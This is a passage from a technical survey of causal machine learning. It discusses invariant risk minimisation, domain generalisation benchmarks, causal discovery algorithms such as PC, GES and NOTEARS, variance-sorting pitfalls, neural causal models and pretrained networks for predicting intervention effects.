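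This can fail when the training environments don't include the relevant change. If only C shifts between environments, the prediction (C + 10E)/11 is optimal in all of them, so it satisfies the condition. Its error is also lower than that of C alone, so IRM selects it. The intervention do(E = 5) then raises the error to 22.5. Kostin and colleagues show the same failure in a larger example, in which IRM learns the same predictor as ordinary training on the pooled data. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx), which penalizes differences in error between environments, also learns that predictor.

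Unmeasured common causes are another problem. Suppose that X := U + noise and Y := X − 3U, where U is unmeasured. In three environments, U stays close to 0, 5 and 10. Within each environment, Y goes up by 1 when X goes up by 1. Between environments, the average of X goes from 0 to 5 to 10 while the average of Y goes from 0 to −10 to −20, so a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. No single line is optimal in every environment, so a linear predictor can't meet IRM's condition. Reddy and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind and found that ordinary regression learned the wrong sign, and that IRM and VREx behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean of X, restored the right sign because these statistics are a proxy for U.

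### Using interventions whose targets are known

IRM treats an intervention as just another environment and does not use what a researcher may know about it. For example, a hard intervention on a variable makes it independent of its causes, and a network's features should reflect that independence.

*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) uses an artificial dataset in which each example is a point in a windmill shape. A binary variable A determines which blade the point is on, and a second binary variable, B, determines its distance from the centre. In the passive data B always equals A, but in the interventional data a fair coin sets B. The network must predict A and B from the point's position, which determines both exactly. It trains on 39,600 passive examples and 400 interventional ones.

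With ordinary training, the network identified A in 99.97% of passive cases but only 58.6% of interventional ones. Since A equals 1 about 60% of the time, always guessing 1 would have done slightly better. The distance from the centre is easier to learn than the curved edges of the blades, so the network had mostly learned to infer A from B. Giving the interventional examples as much total weight as the passive ones raised interventional accuracy to 68.7% and lowered passive accuracy to 93.2%. The features for A and B also became less dependent on each other under intervention, though they remained far from independent.

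Sreekumar and Boddeti's training method, RepLIn, explicitly pushes the two sets of features towards independence on the interventional examples. They report that it was more robust than ordinary training in tests on artificial data, face attribute recognition and toxic text detection. For linear models, they also derive what share of the training data must be interventional to guarantee that the method helps. RepLIn requires more knowledge than IRM, because its user must know which variable each intervention targeted and what that variable's causes are. The user must also have at least a few examples of the intervention. RepLIn therefore protects against a known kind of intervention but offers no guarantee for a new one.

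### Tests on existing benchmarks

Machine learning researchers usually call environments "domains" and call predicting well in an unseen one "domain generalisation". The obvious baseline, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error, has been hard to beat.

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a set of image datasets on which they compared many methods, including IRM and risk extrapolation, under the same conditions. Nastl and Hardt summarise the result as showing that no method systematically outperformed ordinary training. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, also from 2021, tested such methods on medical data with artificial shifts. The methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when a misleading correlation was so strong that an ordinarily trained model relied on it completely and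 did worse than chance once the correlation reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the correlation.

Later results are a little more mixed. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) proposes sampling the training data so that misleading features no longer correlate with the label, and reports a significant gain over 20 baselines on DomainBed. But Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, conclude that methods based on invariance don't consistently beat ordinary training when researchers tune all the methods fairly. The methods that win by a large margin combine several networks or average one network's parameters during training, and neither technique uses causal structure. Vuong and colleagues blame theories that assume many diverse domains. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether the conditions that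 would guarantee success hold.

Nastl and Hardt asked a more direct question, which is whether causal features generalise better than all the features together. They took 16 classification tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had natural domains, such as groups of different races. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they sorted the features by their relationship to the target. For predicting diabetes, for example, there were 25 features:

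- 4 were causal, such as education and former smoking.
- 13 more were arguably causal, such as obesity, which may raise the risk of diabetes but can also result from its treatment.
- 6 were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them, such as high blood pressure.

They then trained about 42,000 models, including tree ensembles, neural networks and five causal methods, on the different sets of features. They chose among the models by accuracy in the training domains, as someone without data from the new domain would have to do.

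In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within statistical error. Their accuracy also tended to drop less between domains, and in 7 tasks the drop was significantly smaller than for models with only causal features. Causal features led to a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the most common outcome for everyone. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all 5 tasks that had them, contrary to the worry that unstable effects would reduce it. In the 8 tasks where IRM and the other causal methods could run, they never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only 1 of 6 tasks.

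Misclassifying a few features would not explain these results. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly, and they left out the skill each question tested, which is clearly a cause of the outcome.

Causal models are at a disadvantage in this comparison because the causal sets are often tiny. For hospital mortality, only 5 of the 7,491 features are causal, so the causal model has far less information. Some loss of accuracy was therefore inevitable. A stronger argument against causal models is that their accuracy did not hold up better in new domains.

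### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict the theory. They conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data, and that advocates of causal methods now need to produce real benchmarks where those methods succeed. As candidates, they suggest predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

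Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal features lost by the most. The features whose relationship with the target had changed most were often those labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income prediction task. For many non-causal features, the relationship had barely changed. A causal predictor should win when the causal relationships are the more stable ones. Machlanski and colleagues infer that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured common causes were present. In either case, the experiment didn't isolate the mechanism the theory describes.

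They also simulated data in which the non-causal features reversed their relationship with the target between training and testing. The causal predictor performed better than the alternative with this reversal, but worse without it. However, the simulation computes the target from the supposedly non-causal features, so the reversal changes the target's own mechanism. The result illustrates that dropping features can improve prediction when they shift enough, but it provides little evidence about whether those features will be the non-causal ones.

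Reddy and colleagues base their account on unmeasured common causes. For instance, states have different rules for who can get food stamps, and few datasets record all the ways the states differ. If an unmeasured variable affects both the features and the target, a change in its distribution can alter the relationship between the target and any measured feature, causal or not. Additional features can help because they carry information about the unmeasured variable. Reddy and colleagues prove that in this situation the best predictor must learn relationships specific to each environment, not only invariant ones.

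These replies are persuasive about what the benchmarks measured. The Σ in Nastl and Hardt's study consists of natural differences between places and groups of people, none of which resembles do(E = 5). The advice to use every feature seems right for predicting outcomes across similar populations. The study is much weaker evidence about deliberate interventions, especially ones that target the effects of Y. But the replies are after-the-fact explanations of the failures, and they don't include a natural dataset where causal features clearly predict better.

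### When invariance helps with limited data

A predictor can be invariant without being limited to causes. Kostin and colleagues use an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer, all of which are equally informative in the sense that each noise term has variance 1. Between the original population and the new one, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, and the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. The errors in the new population are:

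| Features | Error | At t = 1 | At t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

Using all the features is best for shifts below about 1.22, and leaving out only the symptom that shifts is best for larger ones. Using only the causes is never best, because it also leaves out a symptom that remains reliable.

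Choosing correctly requires either knowing which mechanisms will shift or having some labelled data from the new population. Kostin and colleagues study how much labelled data is necessary in linear regression. Even with unlimited data from the original population, telling two candidate predictors apart takes on the order of 1/Δ labelled examples from the new one, where the margin Δ is the difference between the predictors' errors in the new population. They prove that no algorithm can reliably do it with fewer. In the skin cancer example, the margin between the last two rows of the table is 0.83 at t = 3 and 0.056 at t = 1, so the smaller shift requires about 15 times as many examples, though a wrong choice there also adds much less error.

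Their algorithm first trains a predictor on the new data alone and discards any candidate that differs too much from it. It then averages the remaining candidates, discards those too far from the average, and repeats. Up to a constant factor, its error is never worse than that of training on the new data alone. With d features, regression on the new data alone needs on the order of d/ε examples to get within ε of the best linear predictor. If one candidate is already that good and the margins are wide, the algorithm needs only a number of examples roughly proportional to d, no matter how small ε is.

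Causal knowledge helps most when shifts are large, because large shifts create wide margins. It can reduce the number of candidates, which mattered in simulations for medium-sized shifts. With 4 labelled examples from the new population, the algorithm often failed to rule out bad candidates, and it did worse when it started with more of them. With 8 examples, starting with more made much less difference.

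Kostin and colleagues also tried the method on measurements from a physical tunnel with controllable lights and sensors, and on the activity of ten genes in human cells. They predicted one gene's activity from that of the other nine, using data from unperturbed cells and from three interventions. Invariant causal prediction accepted no subset of the nine genes, probably because many unmeasured variables affect these genes. The researchers therefore gave their algorithm all 512 subsets, which requires no causal knowledge, so any gain on the gene data came from having many predictors to choose from.

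## Learning the causal graph when the variables are measured

Invariant causal prediction looks for the causes of a single variable, but predicting the effects of interventions anywhere in a system usually requires the whole graph. Learning that graph from data is called causal discovery. Most methods start from a table with a column for each measured variable and a row for each case, such as a patient or a cell, so they don't apply directly to images.

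### What passive data can settle

Three variables have 25 possible causal graphs without loops. Passive data can rule out many of them by showing which variables are independent or conditionally independent. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one gives no information about the other.

In the chain X → M → Y from the drug example, the dose X and the response Y are dependent, but among patients with the same blood concentration M, they are independent. The reversed chain X ← M ← Y and the fork X ← M → Y, where M causes both of the others, have the same pattern, so independence tests can't distinguish these three graphs.

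The collider X → M ← Y, where two causes share an effect, has the opposite pattern. Suppose X and Y are separate coin flips and M is the number of heads. The coins are independent overall, but when M = 1, one landed heads and the other tails, so seeing X reveals Y. No other way of directing these two edges produces this pattern, so the data determine the direction of both arrows.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) gives the standard test. Two graphs are in the same class if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them. The chain's class contains three graphs, and the collider's class contains only the collider.

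Reading the graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Suppose M := 2X + noise and Y := 3M − 6X + noise. The path through M adds 6 to Y for each unit of X, and the direct arrow subtracts 6, so X and Y are independent, but they become dependent given M. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would return the graph X → M ← Y, which leaves out one arrow and reverses another. Exact cancellation is unlikely if the coefficients are random, but near-cancellation looks the same in a small sample. Cancellation may also be common in systems that regulate themselves, such as a body that keeps its temperature constant.

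An intervention can orient the edges that passive data leave open. Setting M to a new value in the chain's class has a different result for each member:

| Graph | Does X change? | Does Y change? |
|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | No | Yes |
| X ← M ← Y | Yes | No |
| X ← M → Y | Yes | Yes |

Intervening on X is less informative. It changes M and Y if the graph is X → M → Y, but changes neither in the other two graphs, so it can't tell those two apart. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (Brouillard, Squires and colleagues, 2025) cites the general result that intervening separately on every variable but one is enough to identify the graph, and that fewer interventions usually suffice.

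Another way to choose within an equivalence class is to restrict the form of the mechanisms. If every mechanism is linear and the noise is not normally distributed, passive data determine the full graph. The same holds for linear mechanisms with normal noise if all the noise terms have equal variance. But if these assumptions are false, the method can get the direction of an edge wrong even with unlimited data.

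### Searching by tests or by scores

The PC algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who developed it around 1990. It works as follows:

1. Draw an undirected edge between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the edge between two variables if they are independent, either overall or given some set of their neighbours. Try small sets first, and record the set that worked.
3. Wherever X – M – Y remains with no edge between X and Y, check whether M was in the set that separated them. If it wasn't, orient the edges as X → M ← Y.
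4. Orient any other edge for which the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.

In the drug example, PC removes the edge between X and Y because they are independent given M. Since M is in the separating set, it is not a collider, and the algorithm returns X – M – Y without directions. This is correct because the data don't determine the directions.

PC assumes that the graph has no loops, that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones, and that faithfulness holds. Its main advantage is that it does not assume a particular form for the mechanisms, as long as the independence test suits the data. But later steps rely on earlier ones, so one wrong test can remove a true edge and then give several others the wrong direction.

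Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores each graph instead. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how well a graph fits the data and subtracts a penalty for each parameter. GES starts with no edges, adds whichever edge improves the score most until no addition helps, and then removes edges in the same way. It searches over equivalence classes rather than individual graphs because all members of a class get the same score. GES is guaranteed to find the best-scoring class with unlimited data and assumptions much like those of PC, but not with a finite sample. Brouillard and colleagues note that a fast version that assumes linear mechanisms can handle a million variables.

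### Turning the search into continuous optimisation

Ten variables have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs without loops, so no algorithm can check them all one by one. Neural networks avoid searches of this kind by adjusting all their parameters a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way to do the same for graphs. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops.)

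Their method, NOTEARS, assumes linear mechanisms. Let Z be the data table, with n rows and d columns, and let W be a d × d table of weights in which w_ij is the effect of variable i on variable j. NOTEARS looks for the W that minimises

(1/2n) ‖Z − ZW‖² + λ Σ |w_ij|

subject to

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error of predicting each variable from its causes, and the second favours graphs with few arrows. The constraint rules out loops. The matrix A = W ∘ W is W with every entry squared, and its matrix exponential is I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. A diagonal entry of Aᵏ is positive if some route leaves that variable and returns to it after k steps, and 0 otherwise. A graph without loops has no such routes, so only I contributes to the trace, which is d, and h is 0. Any loop makes h positive.

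For two variables with weight a in one direction and b in the other, h is 2cosh(ab) − 2. This is about 1.09 when both weights are 1, falls to about 0.01 when b shrinks to 0.1, and reaches 0 only when one of the weights is 0. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, a standard optimiser can reduce it. NOTEARS minimises the error plus a penalty on h, raises the penalty, and repeats until h is almost 0. It then deletes the weights below a threshold.

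The method takes about 50 lines of code. It can get stuck at a suboptimal solution, though in tests with ten variables its solutions were close to the best. On simulated data with up to 100 variables, it did much better than fast greedy search when the graphs had many edges. Researchers soon extended the idea to neural network mechanisms.

The advantage disappeared on real data. Zheng and colleagues used measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in 7,466 human immune cells, from a dataset that Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. Biologists have an agreed network for these molecules, with 20 edges. The usual measure of error is the structural Hamming distance, the number of missing, extra and reversed edges. NOTEARS and fast greedy search both scored 22, whereas a graph with no edges would have scored 20.

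### How variance can give away the answer

On simulated data with normally distributed noise of unequal variance, NOTEARS often recovered the directions of the edges, even though passive data should determine only the graph's equivalence class. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced this to the scale of the variables.

Suppose that A := noise and B := A + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. Then A has variance 1 and B has variance 2. The squared error of a graph is the variance of the cause plus the variance that remains in the effect once the cause is known. This is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so minimising squared error correctly selects A → B. If A is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance is multiplied by 100. The errors become 100 + 1 = 101 and 2 + 50 = 52, and the method selects B → A. If both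 variables are standardised to have variance 1, the errors are equal. Minimising squared error therefore means drawing the arrow from the variable with less variance to the one with more.

This works in simulations because each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds noise of its own. In the drug example, where every noise term has variance 1, X, M and Y have variances of 1, 5 and 46. Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in data simulated with commonly used settings.

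They then built a simple baseline, sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it, using regression that drops weak predictors. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and a similar method, GOLEM. After standardisation, neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM could recover the graph or even its equivalence class. PC and GES should perform the same whatever the units, because their tests and scores don't depend on them.

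Standardising doesn't remove every such clue. In the drug example, the correlation is 0.89 between X and M and 0.99 between M and Y, because noise makes up a smaller share of the variance further down the chain. An algorithm could guess the direction from this pattern. In the immune cell data, by contrast, varsortability was 0.57, so variance would have been little help to a method that had relied on it in simulations.

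### Using interventions and changes of environment

When the target of each intervention is known, score-based methods need only a small change. The score adds up how well the graph predicts each variable from its causes in every environment, and a variable's mechanism must be the same everywhere except where an intervention targets it. Suppose X causes M and someone sets X. Under the graph X → M, the same mechanism for M can fit the data from before and after the intervention. The graph M → X fits badly because it implies that setting X does not affect M. GIES extends GES in this way, and DCDI does the same with neural networks as the mechanisms, using a smooth penalty on loops like the one in NOTEARS.

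Targets are often unknown, as when a drug acts on something other than its intended target. An early neural method for this case came from Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions*. It keeps a probability for every possible arrow and gives each variable its own small network. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw random graphs according to the current probabilities, and train the networks on passive data. Each network sees only the causes that the drawn graph assigns to its variable.
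2. Collect data under an intervention. If the target is unknown, guess that it is the variable that the networks now predict worst.
3. Draw new graphs and measure how well each predicts the variables other than the target.
4. Raise the probabilities of the arrows in graphs that predicted well, with penalties for having many arrows and for pairs of variables that cause each other.

The guess in step 2 was right 95% of the time with three variables and 71% with eight. The method assumes that all variables are measured and take a limited number of values, and that each intervention affects only one of them.

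Ke and colleagues also tested whether the learned graph helped with unseen interventions. They compared their model with a fully connected version, in which each network sees all the other variables. Both models knew the target and had to predict the remaining variables. The scores are average log-likelihoods, and values closer to 0 are better:

| True graph | Fully connected | Learned graph |
|---|---|---|
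| Fork | −0.5036 | −0.4502 |
| Chain | −0.4562 | −0.3801 |
| Confounder | −0.3628 | −0.2819 |
| Collider | −0.5082 | −0.4677 |

The learned graph did better in all four cases. If the logarithms are natural, it assigned about 4% to 8% more probability to the actual outcomes on average. This is probably because the fully connected model predicts causes from their effects. If someone sets M in the chain X → M → Y, that model still uses M to predict X, although the two are no longer related.

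This demonstration was useful but small. The graphs had three variables, the data were simulated, and the unseen interventions only gave new values to one variable at a time, so the experiment didn't test combinations. The fully connected model is also a weak baseline, because its design gives it no way to stop using M to predict X once someone has set M. A network that received the intervention target as an input and trained on interventional data might have learned to do so.

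When data come from several environments but no one has intervened deliberately, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis can help to choose between graphs. Perry and colleagues use it to define the Mechanism Shift Score. For each graph in the equivalence class, they count the variables whose distribution given their supposed causes differs between two environments, and add up the counts over all pairs of environments. They prove that no graph has a lower total than the true one. With enough environments, the true graph is very likely to be the only one with the lowest total.

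Their bound shows how the required number of environments depends on sparsity. Suppose that each mechanism differs between any two environments with probability ρ, and that the class has three members, as for the chain. With 30 environments and ρ = 0.5, the method finds the true graph with probability at least 96%. The guarantee falls to 27% when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9, because environments add little information if mechanisms rarely change, and every graph needs many changes if nearly all mechanisms do. In simulations, the method often needed far fewer environments than this worst-case bound implies.

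Comparing environments in pairs helps because two environments may differ in only one mechanism even when every mechanism changes somewhere in the full set. In simulations with many environments, running PC on the pooled data recovered only the graph's equivalence class, while the pairwise method recovered the whole graph.

The method doesn't require known intervention targets or linear mechanisms, but it makes the strong assumption that any unmeasured common cause stays fixed within each environment. On the immune cell data, most of the edge directions it found matched the agreed network. However, Perry and colleagues started from that network's equivalence class, so they tested only whether the method could find the directions of the edges, not the edges themselves.

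### Networks pretrained to output a graph

All these methods start from scratch on each dataset. A newer approach trains one network on many simulated datasets with known graphs, so that it learns which patterns in data go with which graphs. Given a new dataset, the network returns a probability for every arrow without further search. Its assumptions are those of the simulator, and they may be harder to spot than PC's stated assumptions.

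Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, tested a network of this kind called AVICI. They simulated the activity of 10 genes with an intervention on each. The F₀.₅ score combines precision (the share of predicted edges that are right) with recall (the share of true edges found) and gives more weight to precision. A perfect score is 1.

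| Method | How it works | F₀.₅ score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Pretrained network | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Continuous optimisation | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Links each target to the genes whose average activity changes | 0.80 |
| GIES | Greedy search | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others, ignoring interventions | 0.53 |

AVICI's lead over DCDI is well within the margin of error. The comparison also favours methods that give each edge a weight, including AVICI, because Sprengel and Velten report those methods' scores at the best possible threshold, which a user could not choose without knowing the true graph.

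AVICI and DCDI needed about 2,800 samples for 10 genes and 4,400 for 40 genes to become competitive. AVICI's accuracy also fell as the number of genes grew. DCDI did not finish within 48 hours on more than 50 genes, and GIES did not finish on more than 80 in one of the two settings. GIES scored only 0.30 with 40 genes. A pretrained network is clearly faster because its training is already complete, but these results don't show that it is more accurate than the best alternatives.

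Pretraining can also supply results for missing experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) describes a network that predicts the results of gene interventions no one has performed. Adding these predictions to the real data significantly improved existing graph-learning methods on one measure, the false omission rate. This is the share of pairs the graph leaves unlinked in which one gene does affect the other, so it doesn't count false links.

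### Results on real interventions

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of graph learning on real interventions. It uses about 325,000 measurements of single cells from experiments that lower the activity of one gene at a time. The cells come from two human cell lines, with interventions on 622 genes in one and 383 in the other. The paper tests PC, GES, NOTEARS, GIES, DCDI, variance sorting and GRNBoost, which is closely related to GRNBoost2 and does not use causal theory.

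No one knows the true graph for these cells, so Chevalley and colleagues compared the learned edges with databases of known gene interactions and with held-out data from the interventions. If a graph has an edge from one gene to another, lowering the activity of the first should change the distribution of the second gene's activity.

Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that used only passive data, contrary to theory and to results on simulated data. Causal methods also did no better than non-causal ones. Chevalley and colleagues attribute these results to the methods scaling poorly and making inadequate use of the interventions. They also list ways in which cells violate the usual assumptions. Genes regulate one another in loops, neighbouring cells influence each other, and the cells are at different stages of their growth cycle when measured. Many genes have a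 recorded activity of exactly zero, which fits few standard noise models.

Methods later designed for the benchmark did better. Among the best was Mean Difference, which measures how much each intervention changes the average activity of every other gene. It can't separate direct effects from indirect ones, since setting X in the chain X → M → Y changes both M and Y. But links with large effects score higher on CausalBench's statistical measures, whether the effects are direct or not, so Mean Difference optimises nearly the quantity that the benchmark measures. Its success is evidence that the interventions contain useful information, but not that it finds the right graph.

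Sprengel and Velten's experiments help explain the gap between performance on simulated and real data. The methods were accurate on simulated data when interventions were strong, samples were large and measurement noise was low. They were unreliable on real data from melanoma cells, where noise and the number of genes limited their performance. The real data had no known graph, so this conclusion also relies on indirect measures.

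Most research on causal discovery uses less demanding tests. Brouillard and colleagues reviewed 167 papers from major machine learning conferences between 2019 and 2024. A fifth used only purely synthetic data. Of the real datasets, 80% had 20 variables or fewer. Among the papers with real data, 35% used only the immune cell dataset from 2005, whose agreed network is uncertain. Versions of the network vary between papers, and many leave out its loops. Karen Sachs, who led the 2005 study, co-wrote the review.

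The review also found that fewer than 10% of papers checked whether the learned model could predict the effects of interventions. When a real dataset included interventions, 89% of evaluations ignored them. Brouillard and colleagues conclude that the field needs considerable progress before its methods can be applied directly, and that practitioners are right to treat learned graphs as a way to explore data rather than as established fact.

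### A checklist for learned graphs

Someone who plans to use a learned graph to predict interventions can check four things:

1. Which assumptions does the method make, and which are plausible here? Loops and unmeasured common causes matter most, because PC, GES, NOTEARS and DCDI all assume that there are none. If a method orients more edges than the equivalence class allows, find out which extra assumption or intervention made that possible.
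2. Is the sample large enough? The guarantees mostly concern unlimited data. Running the method again on random subsets of the cases shows which edges depend on a few observations, and simulating data with the same numbers of variables and cases gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.
3. Does the method beat variance sorting? Run sortnregress on the same data, then standardise the variables and run both again. If a change of units reverses the arrows, the arrows reflect the units.
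4. Does the graph predict interventions that were not used to learn it? Counting wrong edges is not enough. In the drug example, reversing X → M and adding a needless arrow from X to Y each count as one error. But the reversed arrow implies that changing the dose has no effect on the response, while the needless arrow would get a weight near zero and do almost no harm. The test should hold out every case with a given target, not just some of them. If the purpose is to predict combinations, it should hold out combinations as well.

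## Fitting networks that predict the effects of interventions

A causal graph doesn't show how strongly or in what way variables affect one another, so predicting the result of an intervention also requires fitting the mechanisms. Neural networks are an obvious choice because they can approximate almost any function. One approach fits a separate network for each variable in a given graph. A newer approach trains a single network on a huge number of simulated systems. The trained network then predicts the effect of an intervention from a new dataset, without a graph.

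### One network per mechanism

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a neural causal model (NCM) as an SCM whose functions are neural networks. Each variable has its own network, which takes the variable's direct causes and random noise as inputs. If two variables have an unmeasured common cause in the graph, their networks share a noise input.

For variables that are either 0 or 1, training works as follows:

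1. Draw values for the shared noise.
2. For each variable in a recorded case, use its network to compute the probability of the recorded value, given the recorded values of its direct causes and the shared noise.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, and average the product over many draws of the noise. This is the probability that the NCM gives to the whole case.
4. Adjust all the networks to make the recorded cases more probable.

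To carry out do(X = 1), one replaces the network for X with the constant 1 and runs the others as before. An intervention on two variables replaces two networks. A soft intervention replaces the old network with a new one.

Xia and colleagues prove that for any SCM whose variables take finitely many values, some NCM has the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions. This shows only that such an NCM exists. Training on passive data might find a different one, because the causal hierarchy theorem applies to NCMs as it does to other SCMs.

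### A perfect fit can give the wrong effect

Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and match in 90% of cases. The graph has an arrow from X to Y, and the two also have an unmeasured common cause. One NCM that fits these data copies X into Y and flips the result 10% of the time, so under do(X = 1), Y is 1 in 90% of cases. Another NCM copies the shared noise into X and, without using X, copies the same noise into Y and flips that result 10% of the time. Under do(X = 1), its Y is 1 in only 50% of cases. Both NCMs have the right graph and fit the data perfectly, so the prediction for do(X = 1) may depend on accidents of training, such as the networks' starting values.

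This problem can't arise if there are no unmeasured common causes and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Then all NCMs with the right graph and a perfect fit to the data predict the same effects for every intervention.

Some effects are identifiable even with an unmeasured common cause. Take the drug example again, but suppose that an unrecorded trait U, with variance 1, affects both the dose and the response:

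- X := U + noise
- M := 2X + noise
- Y := 3M + 5U + noise

If each noise term has variance 1, a regression of Y on X gives a slope of 8.5, although raising the dose by 1 raises the response by only 6. We can still recover the true effect by multiplying two slopes. M rises by 2 for each unit of X. Among patients with the same dose, M varies only because of its own noise, which is unrelated to U, so comparing these patients shows that Y rises by 3 for each unit of M. The product is 6. This method, called front-door adjustment, works because the dose affects the response only through M, and U doesn't affect M directly. An NCM that has the right graph and fits the data perfectly also gives 6, and its user doesn't need to know the formula.

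Xia and colleagues also use the possibility of multiple answers to test whether an effect is identifiable. They train two NCMs with the same graph to fit the same data, while also training one to maximize the effect and the other to minimize it. If both still give the same effect after training, it is identifiable. In the example where X and Y match 90% of the time, the effect of X on the probability that Y = 1 could be anything from −0.10 to +0.90, so the data don't determine whether it is positive or negative.

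They tried the test on simulated data from eight graphs, four with an identifiable effect and four without. Over 3,000 rounds of training, the gap between the two NCMs shrank towards zero for the identifiable effects and stayed large for the others. In the identifiable cases, the NCMs were about as accurate as a specialised statistical method. A model that treated observing X as setting X got the effect wrong in three of these four cases.

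The test is exact only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so in practice the user must decide how small a gap counts as agreement. The implementation also sums probabilities over every combination of values, about a million for just 20 binary variables. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022), a follow-up, covers counterfactuals and allows any mix of passive and experimental data. Allowing experimental data matters for predicting combined interventions, because the data usually include a separate experiment for each intervention.

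### Whether causal models adapt faster

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model made of causal modules adapts faster after a change. They used two variables, A and B, each with 10 possible values, where A causes B. One model learns P(A) and P(B | A), and the other learns P(B) and P(A | B). Both fit the original data equally well.

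When P(A) changes, the causal model has to relearn only the 9 free parameters of P(A), while the reversed model has to relearn both of its parts, which have 99 free parameters in total. In 10,000 simulated runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. Its lead was greatest over the first 10 to 20 new examples, and the two models eventually did equally well. Bengio and colleagues proposed using this difference to learn the direction of causation, by raising the probability of the direction whose model adapts faster.

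In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues (2021) show that the causal model's speed advantage depends on which variable the intervention targets. They argue that the number of parameters doesn't explain the advantage, because standard guarantees for this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. If each variable can take K values, an intervention on the cause makes the squared distance at least K times as large for the reversed model as for the causal one.

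An intervention that sets the effect, B, at random can favour the reversed model. The causal model then has to learn the same new distribution of B for each of the K values of A, while the reversed model learns it once. The reversed model also has to learn that B no longer carries information about A, but this can be a smaller change if the new distribution of B is far from the old one.

In simulations with 20 values per variable, the causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model was faster on average when the two kinds of intervention were equally common. However, this simulation method tends to make the effect's distribution more even than the cause's, which gives a clue to the direction in passive data, much as differences in variance do in simulated linear systems. In a different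 simulation without this clue, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect.

These results weaken the case for using adaptation speed to find the causal direction. They have little bearing on interventions that nobody has tried, because a model can adapt only once it has data from the new condition.

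### One network trained on many simulated systems

An NCM must be trained from scratch on each dataset and needs a graph. Once trained, a prior-data fitted network (PFN) can be applied to a new dataset without a graph or further training. A PFN is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes a whole table of data as input. TabPFN, the best-known example, learned from simulated tables to predict a missing value in a new table in a single pass.

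Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, adapted this method to interventions. Their network learns by repeating these steps for millions of SCMs:

1. Sample an SCM. Draw a random graph with up to 10 variables, and give each variable a mechanism that takes a weighted sum of its causes, applies one of three simple functions to it, such as squaring, and adds noise.
2. Simulate a passive dataset from the SCM, with between 10 and 2,200 cases.
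3. Simulate new cases and record their features before treatment. Then intervene to set a binary treatment to 0 or 1, and compute each outcome.
4. Give the network the passive dataset, the new cases' features and their treatments. Adjust it to assign a higher probability to the outcomes that the interventions produced.

The network never receives the graph. It has only 7.3 million parameters, and training took at most two days on a single graphics card.

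The simulator draws SCMs from a distribution called the prior, which replaces the graph that an NCM's user has to supply. Robertson and colleagues prove that training steers the network towards the best possible prediction on average over this prior. An ideal network would in effect average the predictions of every SCM in the prior, weighting each by how well it fits the dataset. As with AVICI, the result depends on how well the simulator matches the real system.

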